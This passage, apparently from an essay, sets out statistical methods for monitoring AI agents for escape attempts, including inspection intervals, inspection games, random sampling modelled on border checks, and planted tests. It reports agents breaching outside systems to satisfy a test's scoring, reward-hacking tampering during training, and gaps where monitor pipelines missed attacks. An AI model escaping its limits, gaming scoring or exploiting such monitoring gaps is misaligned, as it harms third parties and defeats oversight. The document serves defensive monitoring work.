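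For agents, the equivalent of conversion time runs from the first step past a limit to serious harm. At OpenAI, 46 days passed between the first unintended internet access on 26 May and the Hugging Face breach on 11 July. But OpenAI rebuilt the server that the agents had been using, and the agents regained internet access only on 8 July. Within about a day they broke into a sandbox belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and within three days they were running code on Hugging Face's servers. An operator that planned its inspections around the 46 days would have been far too slow after the agents regained access.

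A check must also leave time to respond. If one inspection is not reliable enough, several have to fit into what remains:

*longest interval = (time to harm − time to respond) ÷ inspections needed*

Suppose an attempt would take one day to cause harm and the operator would need five and a half hours to respond, which is how long OpenAI's staff took to begin stopping runs after the alert on 19 July. That leaves 18.5 hours to detect the attempt. If each inspection has a 50% chance of detecting it, three inspections would give an 87.5% chance and four would give about 94%. An operator that wants a 90% chance, the level the IAEA called "high" in 2001, therefore needs four inspections in that time, so it must inspect every active run about every four and a half hours.

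OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert of the highest severity is false. With that response time, the operator could inspect at intervals of just under six hours. Raising the detection probability to 90% would help more, since one inspection would then be enough and the interval could be 18 hours even with the slower response. Nuclear inspectors have had a similar debate, and *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) describes a broad range of views on whether to put effort into faster or more sensitive detection. For agents, sensitivity probably deserves more of the effort, because the calculation assumes that inspections are independent, and a monitor that has misread a log once may well misread it again.

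Inspecting runs after they finish can also exceed the time limit. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents reviewed sessions within 30 minutes of ending, which is fast for a session that lasts an hour. But if a run lasts three days, an agent could do all its damage before the first review. If an agent could cause harm within minutes, for example because it holds a password for a payment system, only a check before each action is fast enough.

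### The inspection game

An operator can also set coverage high enough that an agent would expect to lose by attempting to escape. The theory of inspection games models this situation with two players, an inspector who decides how much to check and a watched party who decides whether to break the rules. The theory grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*).

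Let *g* be what the watched party gains from a violation that nobody catches, *b* what it loses if caught, *c* the coverage and *d* the detection probability. Complying is worth zero. The inspector catches a violation with probability *c × d*, so on average a violation is worth

*(1 − c × d) × g − c × d × b*

This falls below zero, and the incentive to violate disappears, when

*c > g ÷ (d × (g + b))*

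Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives an equivalent condition for a country under an arms treaty. The condition does not depend on the number of past violations. If coverage is above the threshold, a rational country never violates the treaty and the record stays empty, but violations would occur if the inspector let coverage fall below it.

Suppose a contractor who configures the operator's agents could save a day's work by giving them a forbidden password, and would lose nine days' pay if caught. With a detection probability of 80%, the operator has to inspect 1 ÷ (0.8 × (1 + 9)), or 12.5%, of the contractor's runs to deter this. If the penalty were only one day's pay, the operator would have to inspect 62.5%. With a detection probability of 13.6%, like that of Anthropic's human testers, even inspecting every run deters the contractor only if the penalty is more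 than about 6.4 times the gain.

Avenhaus's most familiar example is ticket inspection on public transport in Munich. Inspectors should check enough passengers to make the expected fine for riding without a ticket equal to the fare, so the share to check is the fare divided by the fine. For an invented fare of €3 and fine of €60, that is 5%. In 1997 the city's treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. But if inspectors checked everyone, all passengers would pay and there would be no fines. The treasurer was judging the checks by how many violations they found, and a manager who judges the monitoring of AI agents by its empty log is doing the same.

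But if every passenger pays, each check wastes money, so an inspector who can change course at any time will stop checking, and dodging the fare becomes worthwhile again. In the model's equilibrium, some passengers therefore always cheat. Their share equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, or 2.5% if a check costs €1.50. Avenhaus finds the same problem in the treaty game once inspections can raise false alarms, because false alarms leave both sides worse off.

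The model predicts full compliance if the inspector announces a sufficient rate of checking in advance and the other side believes it. An operator could make this commitment by writing the rate into a contract or a policy that a manager cannot change after a quarter without incidents. It should announce the rate but not the schedule, since Avenhaus suspects that Munich's losses were partly due to regular fare dodgers recognising the inspectors.

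Some officials dislike this kind of analysis because it assumes that a country might break a treaty it has signed. Avenhaus answers that nobody can show that compliance is stable without working out what would follow from a violation. An operator that trusts its agents can do the same calculation without accusing them of anything.

People do not always behave as the model predicts, partly because they respond to the risk they perceive. In a 1990 review of 18 police crackdowns, the criminologist Lawrence Sherman found that most seemed to deter offenders at first, but the effect usually began to fade soon, sometimes before the crackdown ended. In some cases, part of the effect outlasted the crackdown. A burst of inspections after an incident may therefore restrain contractors for a while, but it can't replace steady coverage.

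### Do agents respond to penalties?

The game fits people better than it fits the agents in the OpenAI case. Those agents were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test, and many already had the correct answer. They had read online that the test's scoring also checked how a solver reached the answer, so some kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the scoring had no such check, so the extra effort gained them nothing.

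This suggests that the agents were sensitive to what they thought would earn a higher score, which resembles *g* in the formula. There is much less evidence that they weighed *b*. In the reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent noted that the attack was arguably unauthorised and could be risky, then returned to its goal. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems but went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, but they said they did so because the attack was unethical, not because someone might catch them.

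It is also unclear what a penalty would be. Stopping a run takes away the gain but adds no loss, so *b* is zero. The formula then requires coverage of *1 ÷ d*, which is impossible unless detection is perfect. An agent whose model does not change between runs also does not remember earlier punishments, so a crackdown would have no lasting effect on it unless other agents had left notes about them.

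Instructions may work better than threats. In AISI's replay of its July incident, telling Mythos 5 not to attack prevented most of its attacks.

Penalties make more sense during training, when rewards do shape later behaviour. OpenAI found that one of its training runs had rewarded some agents for tampering with their surroundings, and that such tampering had become more common as training went on. Suppose an agent faces an impossible task. Cheating earns 1 point if nobody notices and loses *b* points if somebody does, while stopping honestly earns *s* points. Cheating has the lower average reward if the share of cheats detected is above

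*(1 − s) ÷ (1 + b)*

If a detected cheat and stopping both score zero, the threshold is 100%, so cheating has the higher average score unless the developer catches every case. Giving half a point for stopping lowers the threshold to 50%, and also taking away a point for detected cheating lowers it to 25%. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely, which has the same effect as raising *s*. The formula is only a rough guide to training because training does not simply compare average scores. Penalising the cheats a grader notices may also favour the ones it misses, which would lower the detection probability over time.

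### Matching the method to the operator

A company can rely on the loss calculation if its agents work on files it can restore from a backup. The calculation requires only a cost per run and a rough average loss, and it will usually justify a cheap automated monitor but not full human review. If losses are small, the company may find that it can stop some inspections fairly soon, and it should then do so.

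The loss calculation is a poor guide for an organisation that runs cybersecurity tests or lets agents change live systems, because the result depends on a guess about disasters. Such an organisation should base the interval between inspections on what its agents could do and how quickly, and treat that interval as a requirement. If it can't inspect that often, it can slow the agents down, for example by withholding internet access until a check is done.

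Inspection games are useful for a platform whose customers, contractors or staff configure agents, because these people have something to lose if they are caught. They are less useful against anonymous outsiders who plant instructions for agents to find. An outsider who is caught usually loses only the effort of the attempt, so *b* is close to zero and deterrence would require nearly perfect detection.

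Most operators will face more than one of these situations and can use a different method for each. The imaginary operator might put its 5-cent monitor on all 10,000 weekly runs because of the loss calculation, check its 500 test runs every four and a half hours while they are active, and have a person read 12.5% of the runs that contractors set up. The three methods may also give different amounts of monitoring for the same runs. If a contractor's agents could reach the customer database within an hour, reading one run in eight might deter the contractor but would do little to stop an agent that made an attempt by itself. The shorter interval between checks should then take priority, because deterrence works only on someone weighing the risk.

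## Dividing checks between random and targeted, as borders do

Once an operator knows how many runs it can inspect, it can target those that look risky or pick them at random. Targeted checks usually catch more for the same effort, but only random checks can show how many escape attempts there are. Border agencies face the same choice with travellers, and the United States has used both kinds of check since the 1990s.

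### What each kind of check can show

Suppose agents make ten attempts a week in the operator's 10,000 runs. Reviewers read the 500 runs that look most suspicious and catch every attempt in them. If four of the ten attempts are among those 500, the reviewers find one attempt in every 125 runs they read, which is eight times the true base rate. If they read 500 random runs instead, they find about one attempt every two weeks.

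Now suppose there are 40 attempts a week, and the extra 30 look like ordinary work. The reviewers of suspicious runs still find four, so they cannot tell that attempts have quadrupled. Reviewers of random runs would find about two a week instead of one every two weeks. Likewise, if targeted checks find nothing, the operator learns that suspicious-looking runs are clean but learns very little about the other 9,500. Choosing targets by past detections also creates the feedback loop that Ensign and colleagues found in police patrols.

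### Random examinations at American ports

At official crossings, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) gives most travellers a short interview and a document check. Officers send some for a longer "secondary" inspection, for example because a name matches a database entry or a driver seems nervous. In 1995 the Customs Service, CBP's predecessor, added a random programme called COMPEX, short for compliance examination. According to GAO's *Land Ports of Entry*, a 2019 audit, a computer drew a random sample of private cars that officers had already cleared, and officers gave each one a secondary inspection with a standard set of checks. Any violation they found was one the ordinary inspection had missed.

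CBP could then estimate how many major violations there were in all:

*total = violations found in ordinary inspections + (rate in the random sample × travellers not sent to secondary inspection)*

Dividing the violations found in ordinary inspections by this total gives the share that CBP intercepts.

The early results showed how much good targeting can miss. According to GAO's *Customs and INS* (2001), Customs estimated that its targeted inspections in 2000 were 12.6 times as effective as random ones at land crossings and 15.6 times as effective at airports. Yet it caught only 15.3% of serious violations at land crossings and 20.4% at airports. If "effective" means violations found per inspection, officers at land crossings targeted about 1.4% of travellers, and the other 98.6% accounted for about 85% of the violations. Customs could estimate how much its targeting missed only because it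 also inspected a random sample.

GAO doubted these estimates because of what its staff saw when they watched the sampling at two busy ports. At Los Angeles airport, an inspector monitoring two lines of passengers always chose from the same one. At San Ysidro, on the Mexican border, the sample left out pedestrians and bus passengers, who made up about a third of travellers. Inspectors there examined one selected vehicle only briefly, apparently without interviewing anyone or running the computer checks. The immigration service had its own smaller random programme, but none of its ports completed every scheduled inspection, and San Juan airport completed 45%.

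Leaving people out can bias an estimate in either direction, but hurried inspections always make it too low, because the COMPEX calculation assumes that inspections find every violation. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes CBP, acknowledges this assumption in its *Border Security Metrics Report* (2025). An operator that knows its detection probability can correct for the missed violations by dividing the estimate by that probability.

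Rare violations are hard to measure even with a proper sample. From 2015 to 2018, CBP estimated that over 99% of private vehicles complied with the law. According to DHS, COMPEX produced too few findings for an estimate of how many people enter unlawfully through ports, and CBP could not enlarge the sample without slowing trade and travel.

CBP also considered random examinations for cargo vehicles and decided against them. Officials told GAO that violations were less frequent in cargo, so a useful sample would have to be large, and that each inspection took longer. Those difficulties are real, but the decision left CBP without this check on cargo it believed to be safe. Its published measure is the share of high-risk cargo that it assessed or scanned, which was 97.9% in 2018. Contraband in cargo that CBP had classed as low-risk would not change that figure.

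Treasury OIG's *The U.S. Customs and Border Protection's Oversight of the Merchandise Transported In-Bond* (2022) recommends that CBP consider having ports examine a statistically valid sample of in-bond shipments and record their reasons whenever they waive an examination. In-bond shipments are goods that travel onward inside the country before anyone pays duty on them.

DHS reported that COMPEX was suspended as of February 2024 while CBP reviewed its method. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026) reports that the programme will not operate in the 2026 fiscal year and that officials do not know when it will resume. Random checks are probably easier to suspend than targeted ones, because most of them find nothing and people don't notice the missing results until they need an estimate.

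### Estimating crossings that nobody recorded

Between official crossings, there is no queue to sample from. For many years, the US government used the number of people it caught as a stand-in for the number who got in. It now has two other ways to estimate that number.

The first is to count "got-aways", people officers detect but do not catch. Officers may see them or find footprints, sensor signals or camera images. According to The Washington Times (2026), the Border Patrol caught or turned back 323,555 of the 394,009 people it detected in 2025, or 82.1%. Neither number includes people nobody detected, so the true rate is lower if anyone went undetected. Better surveillance can also lower the rate by revealing got-aways officers would previously have missed.

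The rate depends heavily on which crossers are counted. Axios' *Trump's border blind spot* (2026) reports that officers apprehend only about 33% of the 200 to 300 crossers that a tracking system called SABRE follows each month. This group is small and may be unusually hard to catch, so the 33% doesn't show that the 82.1% is wrong.

The second method, the repeated trials model, tries to estimate the people whom nobody saw. It starts from people whom officers caught and sent back to Mexico, and uses fingerprints to find out how many of them officers caught again. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers:

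1. Officers catch 1,000 people and send them back. A survey suggests that 60% will give up, so 400 try again.
2. Officers catch 280 of the 400. The chance of catching someone on any one try is therefore 70%.
3. For every 70 people caught, 30 get through, so 1,000 apprehensions imply about 430 successful entries.

The estimated number of successful entries depends on how many people give up. If only 50% do, 500 try again, the chance of catching them is 56%, and the same 1,000 apprehensions imply about 790 successful entries. If 70% give up, the estimate falls to about 70.

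DHS's real estimates were almost as sensitive. GAO's *Border Security Metrics* (2021) explains that DHS estimated 173,000 successful entries in 2018 by assuming that 61% of people gave up. When the assumed share was 51%, the estimate rose to 282,000, and at 71% it fell to 63,000.

The model also assumes that officers catch other people who try to evade them at the same rate as Mexican adults travelling without children, and that families and asylum seekers always turn themselves in. The first assumption mattered less in the 1990s, when Mexican adults whom officers quickly sent back made up about 95% of apprehensions. By the late 2010s the calculation used only about 20% of apprehensions. DHS also found an error in its code that had made its estimates for 2006 to 2016 too low by 22% on average. The National Academies' *Administrative Data on Undocumented Migration Across U.S. Borders* concludes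 that government records alone cannot give a reliable estimate, and that such models need strong assumptions that are hard to check.

DHS's two sets of apprehension rates show what can go wrong:

| Fiscal year | Rate among crossers whom officers detected | Rate among all crossers, from the model |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 64% | 38% |
| 2010 | 75% | 42% |
| 2014 | 75% | 63% |
| 2018 | 76% | 77% |
| 2019 | 85% | 90% |
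| 2020 | 75% | 66% |

The model's rate should be the lower of the two because it includes undetected people, but in 2018 and 2019 it was higher. The model estimated fewer successful entries than the number of got-aways officers had counted. Subtracting the got-aways from that estimate gave a negative number of undetected entries, which DHS rounded to zero. DHS warns readers not to conclude that nobody crossed undetected.

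DHS could not run the model for 2021 or 2022 because the pandemic had interrupted the survey. It is considering CBP's simulation of terrain, sensors and patrols, which does not rely on the assumption that people keep trying until they succeed. But DHS's statisticians thought the simulation's estimate of got-aways was too high, and GAO points out that nobody can fully check an estimate of undetected entries against observations.

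Neither method helps an operator that has observed no escape attempts. The model multiplies the number of people caught by the odds of getting through, so if nobody has been caught, its estimate is zero even if detection is poor.

After a first detection, repeat attempts are more useful to an operator than to border officials, because the operator has the whole log. A reviewer can read the rest of the run, count any other attempts and see how many the monitor flagged, without having to guess how many agents gave up. This estimate of the detection probability will probably be too high, since it comes only from runs in which the monitor caught something.

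### How large the random floor has to be

Unlike the Border Patrol, an operator that keeps its agents' logs can draw a random sample of everything they do, so it can avoid most of these assumptions. That sample is its random floor, which it maintains regardless of its record.

Suppose the operator inspects 500 random runs a week and its reviewers notice half of the escape attempts in them, which makes 250 effective inspections. Its agents had made no attempts, but after a change of model they make one in every 1,000 runs. The operator can then expect 0.25 detections a week. It has an even chance of at least one detection within three weeks and, by the rule of three, a 95% chance within 12 weeks, when the expected total reaches three. By then its agents will have made about 120 attempts.

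A faster answer costs proportionally more. The table assumes that each inspection takes five minutes and that reviewers cost $60 an hour.

| Random inspections a week | Time to reach a 95% chance of detection | Attempts by then | Reviewing time a week | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12 weeks | 120 | 42 hours | $130,000 |
| 1,500 | 4 weeks | 40 | 125 hours | $390,000 |
| 3,000 | 2 weeks | 20 | 250 hours | $780,000 |
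| 6,000 | 1 week | 10 | 500 hours | $1.56 million |
| 10,000 (every run) | 4 days | 6 | 833 hours | $2.6 million |

In each row, the operator needs about 6,000 inspections after the change. It has to pay for inspections all year because it doesn't know when a change will come. Improving the reviews may cost less than adding more of them. With 500 inspections a week, raising the detection probability from 50% to 90% cuts the wait from 12 weeks to under seven.

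A floor of this size guards only against large changes. If the base rate rises to one in 10,000, reaching a 95% chance of detection takes 120 weeks.

### Dividing the floor between workloads

A simple random sample spends most of its inspections on the most common kind of work. If only 500 of the operator's 10,000 weekly runs can change live systems, a sample of 500 will include about 25 of them. Sampling separately within groups of similar runs, which statisticians call stratified sampling, lets the operator inspect more of the runs that could do the most harm. It might divide its 500 inspections like this:

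| Group | Runs a week | Random inspections a week | Time to a 95% chance of detecting a rise to 1 in 1,000 in this group alone | Attempts a week still possible after 12 weeks with no detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can change live systems | 500 | 150 | 40 weeks | 1.7 |
| Tests with internet access | 500 | 150 | 40 weeks | 1.7 |
| Coding in a sandbox | 7,000 | 125 | 48 weeks | 28 |
| Summarising documents | 2,000 | 75 | 80 weeks | 13 |

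With a simple random sample, a rise confined to live systems would take about 240 weeks to detect, instead of 40 with the sample in the table. But the extra inspections of live systems leave fewer for coding runs. After 12 weeks without a detection, an operator using a simple random sample could rule out a rate above ten attempts a week across all its runs. With the sample in the table, it could rule out only a rate above 28, because all the attempts might be in the coding runs, where coverage is lowest. An operator that mainly fears damage to live systems should accept this less precise limit, but one that wants to estimate its overall base rate should divide its inspections more evenly.

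The same calculation shows why the operator has to sample workloads that seem safe. If it stopped inspecting document summaries, its sample couldn't rule out an attempt in every one of those 2,000 runs. OpenAI had a gap of this kind in its unmonitored research runs. CBP's argument about cargo partly applies here, since a few inspections of a very safe workload will almost never find anything. But 75 inspections a week can still reveal that a workload is much less safe than the operator believed. If one summary in 100 contained an attempt, the operator would have a 95% chance of detecting one within eight weeks.

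### Drawing the sample and using the results

1. Start from the audit's list of places where agents run, and put each run in one group according to what the agent can reach and what kind of work it is doing. Put anything that doesn't fit into a group of its own, so that it still has a chance of selection.

2. Decide how long a rise in attempts may go undetected, and calculate the random floor from that. Give every group some inspections.

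3. Have a program draw the runs with a random number generator after they finish. An agent can't recognise that it is in the sample if nobody has chosen the sample yet, and a contractor can't learn the schedule. These inspections do not replace the faster checks that dangerous runs need.

4. Do not let reviewers swap one run for another. A reviewer who skips long logs may be skipping the ones most likely to contain an attempt, and the Los Angeles inspector's habit shows how easily people drift from random selection. If someone can't inspect a selected run, record the reason and count it as uninspected.

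5. Weight each finding by the number of runs it represents. Suppose reviewers notice four attempts in the live-systems group and none elsewhere. Each inspected run there represents 500 ÷ 150, or 3.3 runs, so the four represent about 13 attempts, or 27 after dividing by the detection probability of 50%. Without weights, four attempts in 500 inspections would suggest 160 attempts a week, six times too many.

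6. Spend the remaining reviewing time on targeted checks, and keep their results separate. To estimate a total, use the COMPEX method: add the attempts from targeted checks to the weighted estimate for the runs that nobody targeted. Never add the two numbers of inspections together and put the sum into the rule of three.

### When a monitor reads every run

Sampling saves effort, but an automated monitor may make it unnecessary at the first stage. At 5 cents a run, checking all 10,000 runs costs $500 a week, a fifth of the cost of 500 human inspections. If escape attempts rose to one in 1,000 runs, a monitor that detects 89% of them would have a 95% chance of flagging one within two and a half days. Checking only a sample of runs would save little money and make detection much slower.

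This works only if the monitor covers every workload and its detection probability is known. American ports are also moving toward full coverage. GAO told Congress that a 2021 law required CBP to plan for scanning every vehicle that enters by land by 2027. But GAO found in September 2025 that CBP had not defined key performance measures for its new scanners. Without those measures, CBP may not know how much the scanners miss, even if it scans every vehicle.

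People still need to sample the runs that the monitor cleared, as COMPEX did with cars that officers had waved through. If agents make ten attempts a week of a kind the monitor can't recognise, 500 random human inspections will have a 95% chance of detecting one within about 12 weeks. Random inspections take much longer to measure how often a good monitor misses attempts that it usually catches. If it catches 89% of ten attempts a week, it misses about one a week, and the same sample would need about two years for a 95% chance of detecting a miss.

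People should also sample the alerts that reviewers have closed as harmless. If the monitor raises 100 alerts a week, a second person could review ten of the closed ones at random in less than an hour, without seeing the first reviewer's explanation.

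## Measuring detection with planted tests

An operator that has never found an escape attempt can't tell from its record what share of attempts it would catch. Randomly inspecting runs that a good monitor has cleared would eventually show how much the monitor misses, but this could take about two years. A *planted test* is much quicker. Someone puts a fake violation into the stream of runs without warning the reviewers, then sees whether they catch it. The operator knows how many violations it planted, so it can count how many the reviewers missed.

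### From catches to an interval

If the operator plants *m* violations and catches *k* of them, its best estimate of the detection probability is *k ÷ m*. A 95% interval around the estimate runs between the two values of

*(k + 2 ± 2 × √(k × (m − k) ÷ m + 1)) ÷ (m + 4)*

This is a standard formula called Wilson's interval, with 1.96 rounded to 2. With a catch rate of 80%, it gives:

| Planted | Caught | 95% interval for the detection probability |
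|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 37–96% |
| 20 | 16 | 58–92% |
| 100 | 80 | 71–87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76–84% |

If the operator catches all *m* planted cases, the rule of three implies that the detection probability is at least about *1 − 3 ÷ m*. For 30 catches in 30 tests, that is at least about 90%.

The interval matters because the upper bound on the base rate depends on the detection probability. The imaginary operator read 20,000 coding runs and counted them as 16,000 effective inspections, assuming that it catches 80% of attempts. If that 80% comes from 16 catches in 20 tests, the cautious choice would be to use the low end of the interval, 58%. That would leave 11,600 effective inspections and raise the upper bound from one in 5,300 to one in 3,900. At the same catch rate, the cautious bound would be one in 4,700 with 100 tests and one in 5,100 with 400, so the first hundred tests provide most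 of the benefit.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, so twenty copies of one fake password theft are little better than a single test. Planting a hundred varied tests at five a week would take 20 weeks and add at most 25 minutes a week to the reviewers' reading.

### Fake guns at airports

Airports have used planted tests for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes threat image projection, a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was about to introduce. A computer randomly adds images of guns and other threats to X-rays of passengers' bags and records how the screener responds. Officials also hoped that the system would make screeners more diligent. People tend to miss targets that rarely appear, and fake threats should reduce this tendency by making targets more common.

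The records can show when detection fails as well as how often. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on airport security, describes a study of planted images in which screeners' hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when they were busy, by 2% at first and then faster. The European Union lets screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little was known about how their performance changes over time.

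Planted images are less useful for judging individuals. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling results to get a large enough sample, using a large and representative library of images, and allowing for how hard each image is. A reviewer of agents' logs who catches eight of ten planted cases could have a true detection probability from 48% to 94%, so a ranking of reviewers based on ten tests each would mostly reflect luck.

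The computer adds the fake gun to the image, so the test covers only the person looking at the screen. It can't show whether the machine would have revealed a real gun, or whether the bag would have gone through the machine at all. Covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a forbidden item through a checkpoint, cover the whole process. John Roth, then the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, told senators in *Frustrated Travelers* (2016) that his office had carried out eight audits of this kind since 2004. The department runs US checkpoints through the Transportation Security Administration (TSA).

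Screeners reportedly failed 67 of 70 covert tests in 2015 (The Washington Times, 2015). Three catches in 70 give a confidence interval of about 1% to 12% for the detection rate. The testers were ordinary auditors, so the TSA could not blame the result on unusually skilled opponents. Roth called the results of a second round at eight airports that year "disappointing and troubling" (The Washington Times, 2015). Investigators blamed the technology and the TSA's procedures as well as human error. Planted images would have shown only some of the human errors.

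Roth told Congress that the results of that second round are classified as Secret, so outsiders can't tell from them whether detection had improved. Secrecy has some justification, since a detailed report would help smugglers. Publishing only the detection rate would help them much less, and it would let the public see whether detection had improved.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The NRC, which regulates American nuclear plants, tests each one about every three years with a mock attack. Its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how this worked in 2025. Inspectors first walked round the site, studied its defences and used a model of the plant to talk through possible attacks. They then wrote scenarios aimed at the plant's likely weaknesses, with help from serving members of US special operations forces. A mock attacking force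 with simulated weapons tried to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or spent fuel. One team of guards fought the attackers while another went on protecting the plant.

The commission ran 33 exercises in 2025, including some at a factory that handles nuclear fuel. It judged 30 effective, two ineffective and one marginal, meaning that the guards lost part of a set of equipment but not all of it. The 30 successes give an interval of 76% to 97% for the success rate. From 2018 to 2025, the commission judged eight exercises ineffective, never more than two in a year. This is far better than the 27 failures at 57 plants by 1998, although the tests and the attackers have changed since then.

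These exercises and the airport tests measure different things. The NRC's attackers look for weak points, so 30 successes in 33 are better evidence of strong defences than the same score against randomly chosen attacks would be. But the guards know they are in an exercise, so a success is weak evidence that they would notice an attack on an ordinary night.

The NRC plans to switch to security exercises run by the nuclear plants themselves, to help them find their own deficiencies. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman compares the new exercises to professional wrestling and warns of conflicts of interest. The comparison is unproven, but the conflict is real, because a plant that writes its own test can choose one it expects to pass. For the same reason, an operator of AI agents should have someone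 outside the monitoring team write its planted cases.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have tested

AI companies test their monitors by planting *synthetic transcripts*, which are invented logs of an agent doing something harmful, and checking whether the monitors flag them. GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, assessed this practice in its 2026 paper *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, which covers monitors that read logs after the agent has acted. GovAI found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had published anything about such monitoring, and that neither had published enough for outsiders to judge how well it works.

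OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI considers this weak evidence, because employees may report only obvious cases. Suppose agents make 100 attempts, of which 20 are obvious and 80 subtle, and the monitor catches all the obvious ones and a quarter of the subtle ones, or 40 in total. If employees report ten attempts, all of them obvious, the monitor will have flagged all ten but missed 60% of all attempts. The rate of agreement would fairly estimate the detection probability only if employees were as likely to notice a subtle attempt as an obvious one.

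Anthropic has published more. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on its Mythos Preview model gives these results:

| Material that the monitors read | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| Synthetic samples of an agent's reasoning, one response at a time | 72% |
| Transcripts that staff made in an internal attack exercise | 5 of 5 |
| Real internal transcripts chosen for recklessness or security risk | 5 of 7 |
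| The best attack strategy found by a tester from METR | About 0% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | About 1% |

The 72% comes from a monitor that reads only what the agent wrote, and the other detection rates come from one that also reads the prompts. No single rate in the table can be used as the detection probability. Anthropic thinks its model would be unlikely to find the tester's best strategy unaided. If so, the 0% describes a worst case and shouldn't be averaged with the others, though a company that worries about a determined attacker still needs to know it.

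All these figures measure how often the monitor flags a case, before any person has seen it. Anthropic's pipeline has a second stage that discards 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads prompts, then summarises the rest and shows a researcher about 30 summaries a week. To test this stage, Anthropic planted the five transcripts from its internal exercise in one day's traffic, and four got through. With only five transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 96% (first row of the interval table). Anthropic had not run a similar test on flags from the other monitor, and it regularly changed the second stage's filters without checking how many real cases the new filters would discard.

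The gap also appeared in real incidents. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the second stage surfaced neither, probably because it emphasised different risks. Counting flags would give a score of two out of two, even though neither case reached a person through the pipeline.

The gap between flags and human reviews has since widened. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50, or one flag in 2,000. If the 50 were chosen at random, an attempt that the monitor flags 90% of the time would reach a person 0.045% of the time. The second stage selects the most worrying cases, so the true figure should be much higher, but the flag rate isn't enough to estimate it.

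### The figures GovAI wants published

GovAI asks companies for four figures and sets a condition on the tests behind them.

1. **The share of agents' outputs that monitors read, for each type of deployment.** Anthropic publishes this. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's later risk report, lists rates from 100% of one kind of traffic down to 0.02% of another. It adds that the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. OpenAI's 99.9%, from March 2026, applied only to coding agents.

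2. **The share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to a person.** The nearest published figure is Anthropic's four out of five, which covers the second stage of one monitor.

3. **The share of those that reviewers escalate.** Anthropic's April report gives no such rate. It acknowledges that the company had not evaluated how well its later investigations catch misaligned behaviour.

4. **The time between an attack and its detection.** Real cases give some idea. A letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress points out that an incident in April 2026 went unnoticed for about three months. It also argues that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught it.

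5. **Synthetic attacks that resemble real ones.** Without this condition, the second and third figures mean little.

Companies should also say whether the first figure counts single exchanges or whole runs. A monitor that samples 0.2% of exchanges has a 33% chance of reading at least one exchange in a run of 200, although the exchange it reads may be harmless.

### From the planted case to the escalation

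The figure that the operator needs for its upper bound is the chance that a violation gets all the way to someone who can act on it. Suppose it plants 1,000 violations in runs that its monitor covers:

| Stage | Share that passes | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags the run | 90% | 900 |
| Pipeline sends the flag to a person | 70% | 630 |
| Reviewer escalates it | 80% | 504 |

The end-to-end detection probability is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 50%, although no single stage looks especially bad. A record with no escalations is therefore compatible with about six attempts if the monitor reads every run, and 24 if it reads only a quarter of them. Using the flag rate alone would reduce the estimate for a monitor that reads every run to 3.3.

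Each stage's detection rate has to be measured on cases that passed the stage before. If a test gives reviewers cases that the monitor would have missed, it may make them look worse than they are, because those cases are probably harder. It is simpler to plant a case at the start, follow it to the end and record where it was lost. If 50 of 100 planted cases end in an escalation, the interval for the whole chain's detection rate is 40% to 60%, and the operator doesn't have to assume anything about how the stages interact.

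The record of losses also shows which stage to fix. In this example, a perfect monitor would raise end-to-end detection only to 56%. Sending reviewers 90% of the flagged violations instead of 70% would raise it to 65%. But a looser filter lets through more false alarms. If it discards 90% of all flags instead of 95%, the reviewers' queue doubles, and they may recognise fewer than 80% of the violations in it. The operator should test the whole chain again after the change.

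Tests of separate stages can also miss a broken connection between them. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran contractors' traffic without the filters that block dangerous biological content. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the setting that turned off blocking also turned off the record of what the filters would have flagged, and no flagged traffic reached any reviewer. The classifier could have passed every laboratory test during those 11 months, but one harmless planted request, sent through a contractor's account and followed to the reviewers' queue, would probably have exposed the fault. These filters guard against misuse by people, not escapes by agents, but a system for detecting escapes could have the same kind of fault.

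A planted case can also measure delay if the operator records when it was planted and when someone escalated it. An escalation that arrives after the harm should count as a miss. So should one that nobody acts on, as happened with OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026. To test the response to an escalation, the operator can plant a case in a disposable run and see whether the people on call stop the run.

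### When planted tests mislead

Planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones. Fake threat images at airports sometimes have visual flaws or show implausible objects, and an invented log may describe a malicious agent where a real one would just be in a hurry. An earlier version of Anthropic's monitor flagged 92% of synthetic transcripts of dangerous behaviour and six of seven real ones. A newer version flagged every synthetic transcript but only five of the seven real ones. Seven cases are too few to establish a trend, but they are a reason to be cautious about results from planted tests.

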